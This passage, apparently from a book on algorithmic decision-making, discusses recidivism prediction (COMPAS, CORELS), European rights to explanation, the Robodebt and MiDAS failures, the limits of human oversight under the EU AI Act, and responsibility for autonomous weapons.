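Dressel and Farid drew more attention for another result. They had 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants, and the participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. This seemed to show that courts gain almost nothing from statistical prediction, but Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal courts, disputed that conclusion. A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), found nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on other data, especially when the participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback,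 so a court probably does gain something from a formula, though this does not mean the formula has to be secret.

Dressel and Farid contrasted their model's two inputs with the 137 they attributed to COMPAS. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, replied that most of those inputs are used to assess offenders' needs and that the risk score uses only six. If so, the contrast was exaggerated, but the case for secrecy looks even weaker, because there was little complexity to protect.

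Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for the best model that a person could read in a few seconds. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches through lists of if-then rules for the one with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS therefore works out the lowest value that any list with a given beginning could reach, and discards all such lists if that value is worse than the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules would score better on the training data. For Broward County it produced this:

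1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the list predicts a new arrest. If she commits no further offences before she turns 24, the prediction changes to no arrest. The list also predicts no arrest for a 40-year-old man with three prior offences. If earlier arrests count as prior offences, Loomis's 12 would have led the list to predict a new arrest at any age.

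The list was right in 66.5 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, which is no real difference. Interpretable models have also matched opaque ones on data from Kentucky, so the result is not limited to one Florida county.

The list is easy to criticise. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that it rates him as a risk because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can tell the judge so. COMPAS may treat him the same way, but outsiders could not easily show it. An interpretable model can still be unfair, although its unfairness is easier to argue about when people can read the rules. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS was much more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones, and the CORELS list has similar racial differences in its errors.

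### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, argues from results like these that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, developers should build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy always requires opacity. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of convictions, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In her project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

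She suggests this may be common because many different models do almost equally well when outcomes are hard to predict. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple. New arrests are hard to predict; every serious method gets about a third of its predictions wrong.

Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model; otherwise, it is wrong about some cases, possibly including the reader's own. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both correlated with race in American data. A second model could closely imitate its predictions by using race, which would wrongly suggest that a defendant was rated high-risk because he is Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it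 fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The racial gap in errors is a separate finding that does not depend on how COMPAS works.

COMPAS is also unusual in that its opacity comes, in Burrell's terms, from secrecy and not from the scale of a machine-learned model. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if they were allowed to see it, so publishing it would remove the opacity. Rudin sees no commercial reason for a company to publish its model, because a court would be unlikely to pay for a licence to use three rules.

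Her argument about typing errors is weaker. She assumes that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers and that staff mistype 1 per cent of them. Most defendants would then have at least one error (1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent). If COMPAS uses only six inputs, as the company claims, the figure would be about 6 per cent. People outside the company cannot easily tell which figure is closer to the truth, which supports her main complaint.

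Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The weaker rule seems easy to justify, because buyers need that comparison to judge whether an opaque model performs well enough to make up for its opacity.

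The argument has much less force for images and language. In the Broward data, people had already reduced each defendant's history to a few meaningful facts. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless, and a neural network has to learn which combinations matter. A model that only counts words cannot distinguish "the lender sued the borrower" from "the borrower sued the lender". Such a model can filter spam tolerably well, but no simple model translates a contract or summarises a court file nearly as well as a large language model.

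Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Her answer is a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples from the training images, and that is about as accurate as the opaque network it came from. This is an improvement because the comparisons are part of the calculation, but a user still cannot see why the network considers two patches of feathers alike. Where an opaque model is more accurate, London's argument from medicine applies, and refusing to use the model means accepting more errors. But opaque models usually aren't more accurate at predicting arrests or loan defaults. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest whose entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which was as accurate as the others and won a special prize.

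### What European lenders must explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision, but then the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Someone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both rights depend on whether the decision was automated, and a lender that buys scores from an agency can say that its own staff made the decision.

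The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This rested on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges also worried about a gap in protection. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the bank did not have the information about the score's logic, and that SCHUFA, which did, would otherwise have had no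 duty to give it to the applicant.

The CJEU's test is more demanding than Wisconsin's. The Wisconsin court accepted a judge's own account of how much a score had influenced him, whereas the CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with poor scores. Under the CJEU's test, a bank's refusals still count as automated if an employee simply signs every one. It is unclear whether the test also covers a lender that rejects, say, two thirds of applicants with poor scores. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception covered SCHUFA.

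The CJEU held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that, once the rule applies, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues had argued in 2017 that it contained no real right of this kind. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know why.

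The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people cannot understand a complex formula. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, for example that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill.

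Such an answer avoids part of Rudin's objection. If the company reruns its real model with one fewer bill, the result is that model's actual output, not an estimate from a separate model. But the customer learns only the effect of the change the company chose to test, not how the result would differ if she also moved house or lost her job.

A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the judges nor anyone else outside Northpointe saw the formula. A confidential review does not help the customer understand her score, but it lets someone independent check that the explanation is true. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a new score based on 12 criteria that consumers could check,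 which suggests that secrecy was not essential to its business.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to explanation. It covers decisions that organisations base on systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. The Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

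The original date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so lawyers may dispute whether the delay applies to it, but December 2027 is the safer date for a borrower to count on.

### Why people may be owed reasons

A right to explanation costs companies money and may sometimes rule out the most accurate model, so it needs a justification. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests within institutions that they did not design and usually cannot leave. Before a decision, they need to know the rules well enough to plan. Afterwards, they need to be able to spot and challenge a mistake or an unfair rule. A borrower who knows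 that late payments count against her for two years can decide when to apply for a mortgage. If she learns that the agency has confused her with someone of the same name, she can have the record corrected. A secret score would not help her do either, even if it were more accurate.

Lenders reply that borrowers who know the scoring rules will manipulate their scores. Rudin answers that a good score rewards behaviour that makes someone more likely to repay, so a borrower who improves her score by paying bills on time has not cheated anyone. This argument is convincing for payment records but less so for signals that are easy to fake. A lender could reasonably keep its fraud checks secret and publish the rest of its criteria.

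Vredenburgh's argument concerns the individual, but other philosophers have started from the power of institutions. John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, warned in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions could come to depend on algorithms that citizens cannot follow. He argued that good results alone would not make such decisions legitimate, because people must also be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them.

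Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community. He holds that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of that community can establish that those who hold it have the authority to do so and are using it properly. On this view, *Loomis* involved a wrong even if the sentence was correct and Loomis himself had no complaint, because the people of Wisconsin could not find out how a tool their courts used rated defendants. This reason for requiring explanations is stronger for a court than for a phone company, although a credit agency whose scores nearly every bank uses has more power over people than many public offices do.

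### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues doubt that people meet the standard that these arguments set for machines. They review evidence that people often do not know what caused their own decisions and give sincere but inaccurate reasons for them. An American jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict, and nobody requires a neurological explanation of a judge's sentence. People explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, not the workings of their nerve cells. Zerilli and his colleagues argue that an algorithm's explanation should be of the same kind, and that regulators who demand more may lose useful tools without gaining any real transparency.

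They are right about much of this. The trial judge in *Loomis* may have been honestly mistaken about how much the scores affected him. Seeing every weight in a network would also be pointless for most borrowers. The CJEU similarly said that a complex formula is not an explanation.

But a judge who gives reasons also commits to a principle. If a judge writes that he ruled out probation because the offender had broken its terms before, an appeal court can check whether that happened and whether the law treats it as a good reason, and the next defendant can ask for the same treatment. This is true even if the stated reason doesn't accurately describe the judge's thinking. An after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model creates no such commitment, so the model may treat the next person quite differently even though the same explanation seems to fit.

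The number of people affected also matters. A harsh judge affects the defendants in one courtroom, but a faulty formula treats everyone in the state the same way. *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's account of Dressel and Farid's study, says that courts had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders. It seems reasonable to hold a tool with that reach to a higher standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified for other reasons.

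Finally, nobody knows how to reveal a judge's inner workings, but Northpointe could have published its formula, so human opacity is a poor excuse for the company's secrecy. Wisconsin's requirement that judges give independent reasons doesn't solve this problem. The score makes no difference to the sentence when those reasons are enough by themselves, but when it decides a close case, the defendant has good grounds to ask how it was calculated.

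## Automated welfare debts and the legal duty of human oversight

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a simple formula to claim money that welfare recipients did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The case weakens the hope that readable models will protect the people they affect, because a clerk could have reproduced the sums with a calculator. To prevent such failures, lawmakers often require a person to oversee the system, as the European Union does in its AI Act. But there is little evidence that overseers reliably catch errors, and a person who checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

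### From case officers to automatic letters

Australia's working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings, and the welfare agency, now called Services Australia, can compare the reports with tax records. But the tax records gave income for a longer period, often a whole year, and did not show when in that period the person earned it. A mismatch was therefore a reason to ask questions but did not prove an overpayment.

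Compliance officers used to ask those questions. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces part of the official inquiry's report. An officer could speak to the recipient and, if necessary, get payroll records from the employer. Averaging income was not new, as BTW Media points out, but Robodebt changed the scale and who had to produce the evidence.

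The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and moved online the following year. A computer found the mismatches and sent letters asking people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If a mismatch remained unexplained, Services Australia averaged the person's income over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and claimed the difference as a debt. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The 2015 federal budget projected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included the scheme.

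### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and each dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
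| Income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

She reported her income truthfully and correctly received A$7,150, but averaging puts her entitlement at only A$1,300. The agency would claim the A$5,850 difference even though she owes nothing, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

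The method can produce errors even for someone who is on benefit all year. A casual worker who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due no benefit in the first and A$550 in the second. Averaging treats him as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight and so due A$100 each time, which creates a false debt of A$350 for every such pair of fortnights. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If he earns A$200 and then nothing, his benefit should fall by A$50 in the first fortnight, but averaging treats him as earning A$100 in each and leaves his benefit unreduced.

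Under these rules, averaging gives the right total for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It also works for someone who is on benefit for the whole period and whose earnings never cross A$100 or A$1,200 a fortnight, the points at which the effect of an extra dollar changes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not have such steady work. He notes that students are especially likely to be affected by averaging errors because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

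No part of this calculation needs machine learning, and it is as easy to follow as the three-rule list for predicting arrests. Rudin's recommendation to use interpretable models instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions would therefore have changed nothing. A recipient might still find the debt baffling if the letter did not explain the averaging, but officials and their lawyers had no excuse for not understanding it.

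### Why nobody stopped it

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt, the formula produced a figure and the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with years-old payslips from employers that had closed. Self-Employed Australia quotes the inquiry's finding that internal legal advice also seemed to be based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, which would justify the penalty as well.

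The scheme also removed the officer who might have noticed that a supposed debtor had been out of work. It sent 20,000 letters a week, and examining every case as thoroughly as before would have taken roughly 50 times as much work, which the scheme had to avoid to save money.

Legal warnings came before the scheme started. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, traces them to January 2015, when a brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, said that averaging might require a change in the law. The department responsible for social security policy raised the same concern that month and the next. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the concern. The government started the scheme without changing the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone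 could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the agency did not appeal. It continued to use averaging until it conceded a court case in November 2019.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government later admitted it had no proper legal basis for these debts, which came to at least A$1.763 billion. The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund about A$751 million that it had already collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

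The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Her report called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the commission found that the scheme's income averaging broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

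New evidence from her inquiry also led lawyers for the recipients to reopen the first class action settlement, which had paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme was meant to save money, but compensation has reached about A$587 million, on top of the refunds.

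### Michigan's false fraud findings

The American state of Michigan made a more serious accusation, fraud, using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, MiDAS could decide without human intervention that people had committed fraud when they claimed unemployment benefit. Claimants faced penalties of four times the disputed sum, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

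MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in less than two years. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This figure covers only the first batch, though people often quote it as the system's error rate. A wider review of more than 62,000 cases reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent (WKAR, 2017). The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

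Officials refused to explain how or why MiDAS had produced these accusations, according to Government Technology. This secrecy was in addition to the faults that Michigan's system shared with Australia's. Michigan kept the system but began to require a person to verify each fraud finding.

The agency's own records suggest that human review might help only partly. In 2018 the journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that 85 per cent of the fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those in which staff had some involvement. The comparison is not a fair test of human review, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, staff involvement was not an effective safeguard if 44 per cent of the resulting findings were wrong.

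### The overseer in European law

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text, lists what the overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

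- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration and border control.

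The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has further duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must check that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation after the decision.

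Some of these duties might have stopped Robodebt. A year's income divided by 26 is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the rule on data might have prevented its use. An agency that took the duty to suspend seriously would have switched the scheme off after the first rulings against it.

The overseer would probably have made less difference. The system was doing what its designers intended, so an official who compared the income with the tax record and repeated the division would have approved the debt. To find the error, the official would have had to ask for payslips or question whether averaging was lawful. Asking for payslips would have taken time, and questioning the averaging would have taken considerable courage, since two ministers had already been told of the legal doubt.

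The Act might not have applied to Robodebt in any case. It covers machines that infer from their input how to produce an output, a definition that Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a fixed averaging formula seems to fall outside the Act. The Act would also exclude the old, hand-written programs that worried Weizenbaum.

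None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk by use, such as deciding on benefits, credit or jobs | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
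| Already in use before the relevant date, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A welfare agency that introduces a system in November 2027 and does not change its design could use it for almost three years before having to comply.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

The best-known criticism of such duties, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), predates the final Act. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen required officials to keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

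A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, because an agency can have someone sign each one. Requiring officials to use discretion is a stronger safeguard, but they often use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges err in the other direction, regularly overruling algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

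None of the policies defined meaningful oversight precisely. They suggested that overseers should be free to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence. Green found studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Like Bainbridge, he concludes that overseers have an almost impossible job, because they have to correct a system that the agency bought for predicting better than they do.

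His other objection, a political one, is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame a junior employee when it fails. Official policy then supports what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detective had made a mistake, but the chief had chosen the technology and had himself admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

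Green thinks that even overseers who corrected every false match could still leave a city with more surveillance than its residents would accept. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent correction.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green does not want to remove people and let the machines run alone. He wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the system is suitable. Some uses should be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open, rigorous tests:

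| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the officials who will do the job, and the agency would keep tracking overrides after the launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve the system. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology.

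The first stage would have tested Robodebt severely. The agency had years of files in which officers had established people's actual earnings. It could have run the averaging formula on a few thousand of them and counted the false debts, as a clinic tests a mammogram program on its own past images. That would have taken weeks and cost very little compared with A$587 million.

It is less certain that the second stage would have worked, because ministers approved Robodebt without fixing the legal problem. Approval does little good if the people giving it do not see the evidence or do not want to see it. Publication matters more, since a welfare lawyer who read that the agency planned to average annual income would probably have spotted the flaw at once. The process would also slow down good systems, a drawback that Green says little about. If a new program would let a benefit office pay people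 correctly a month sooner, a year of review harms those who are waiting.

### What defenders of the duty can say

When the Commission proposed the Act, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" alongside other safeguards, but never claimed that an overseer was enough. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met requirements on matters such as data and accuracy. Green studied people's judgments on single decisions. Oversight under the Act also includes watching for patterns of errors and suspending the system, and his evidence is less relevant to those tasks.

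There is also some evidence that staff can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A 2020 evaluation, which Green acknowledges, found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistaken scores. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may be why they did better than people who see little besides an algorithm's output. If so, an overseer needs independent information about the case more than an explanation of the algorithm.

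Some defenders of human oversight would keep a person involved even if accuracy did not improve. Reuben Binns, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2020 that treating people justly as individuals sometimes requires human judgment, because no set of rules can anticipate every relevant circumstance. That is a good reason to let an official waive a debt for someone in hospital, but a weaker reason to have an official confirm thousands of debts a week.

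Courts can also enforce the duty to some extent. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its employees had reviewed automated decisions to dismiss drivers. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers kept their rights under data protection law. The evasion Green describes therefore does not always succeed, but these drivers had to go to court to defeat it.

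### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The newest experimental evidence supports Green's argument. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The decisions were not real, but the participants were the kind of people companies will appoint as overseers.

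The AI Act's duties do not yet apply, so the only evidence about them concerns how organisations are preparing. A consultant who helps deployers prepare writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that the same gaps keep appearing, beginning with the belief that compliance is the vendor's job. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is checking. Both are personal impressions, and neither measures how many overseers have the training and authority the law requires.

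Regulators could collect better evidence before December 2027. An agency could mix a few hundred cases with known errors into its overseers' ordinary work and record how many they catch. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but without one neither the agency nor the regulator can tell whether the oversight works. If the overseers miss most of the errors, the agency should not count their review as a safeguard.

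## Weapons that select their own targets

An army cannot undo a mistaken strike the way an agency can refund a false debt. Some weapons nevertheless choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The case for them is strong when the target is an incoming missile, because a person may be too slow to stop it. The case is much weaker when an opaque system has to tell soldiers from civilians, and armies publish no record of how well such systems do this that compares to Waymo's mileage and crash lists. Governments have not agreed on binding rules, and at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on the subject.

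### Approval, veto and activation

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). "Engage" here means attack. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. For example, a munition needs only a few fixed rules to circle an area until it detects a signal that matches an enemy radar and then dive at the transmitter.

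People can have very different roles in an attack:

| What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | No attack happens | A remotely piloted drone whose operator confirms the target |
| Can only veto an attack | The attack goes ahead | A ship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode, with an operator watching |
| Only activates the system | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | The radar-hunting munition, once it is out of radio range |

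Specialists call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the second and the third. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the 2012 wording, which expressly included weapons that an operator can override. Including them seems right, because an override helps only if the operator notices the error in time.

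Approval can also become a formality. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, notes that software can greatly increase the number of possible targets while cutting the time for an attack from hours to minutes or seconds. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve each target can do little more than veto it, and automation bias makes a veto less likely.

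### What opacity adds

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera give the example of an opaque image-recognition system that labels an unarmed person as a threat. A security guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and leaves the person alone. If the same system controls a weapon, it attacks the person. Users could keep the weapon away from places where such mistakes are likely, but only if they knew which mistakes to expect.

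A commander can foresee the worst error of a radar-hunting munition. It will attack a matching transmitter even if the enemy has parked it beside a school, so she can keep the munition away from towns. A neural network trained to recognise tanks from photographs is harder to limit because it may rely on their tracks, their paint or the fields behind them, and the commander cannot tell which farm vehicles it will mistake for tanks.

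Even a known error rate means little without knowledge of the place. Suppose that a weapon's software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks:

| Place | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front line | 40 | 20 | 38 | 0.1 |
| Road out of a besieged city | 40 | 10,000 | 38 | 50 |

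The software is equally accurate in both places, but on the road it would hit more civilian vehicles than tanks. A commander who knew this could refuse to use it there. If the system is opaque, she also can't be sure that the 0.5 per cent figure holds, because overloaded trucks full of refugees may look unlike the civilian vehicles in the tests. Unlike breast clinics, she also faces an enemy with good reason to find out what confuses the software.

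### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they assume that person can predict and control it. If the machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, both may be unable to do so. It would then be unfair to blame them, yet there is nobody else to blame.

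In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be guilty of a war crime if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed enemy soldiers who had clearly signalled their surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make choices they had not intended. The commander ordered the mission but did not order or foresee the killing, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less her orders determine what it does. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to be in full control but is not fully responsible either. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

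One reply is that commanders answer for the decision to deploy a weapon. An officer who orders artillery fire on a village does not know where each shell will land, but she is still responsible for firing on it. Similarly, an officer would be reckless to release an autonomous weapon in a crowded city without knowing how often it mistakes cars for tanks, and her ignorance would count against her.

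This reply covers many realistic cases, but not all. Suppose the army tested the weapon properly, the officer respected every limit, and the network still failed in a way nobody had seen before. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

Another reply is that institutions can assign liability in advance, whether or not anyone is at fault. Many legal systems already do this for the keepers of dangerous animals. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons. This would give states a financial reason to test their weapons thoroughly. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to deserve the blame. But it could provide much of what accountability requires if the state also kept records, explained the failure and corrected it. The main weakness is that people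 harmed by a foreign army can seldom take it to court.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" since about 2013, often without saying exactly what it means. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions in 2018:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
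- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves every attack, but has no meaningful control if he knows nothing about the targets.

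A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition wants to destroy the enemy's air defences and spare civilians. The munition responds to the first reason, because it looks for radar signals, but not to the second, because it cannot detect a school. It therefore fails the tracking condition in a town, though it could meet it over open sea with no civilian ships nearby. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, because the commander can learn in an afternoon which signals the munition attacks and how long it flies, and she can accept responsibility for launching it.

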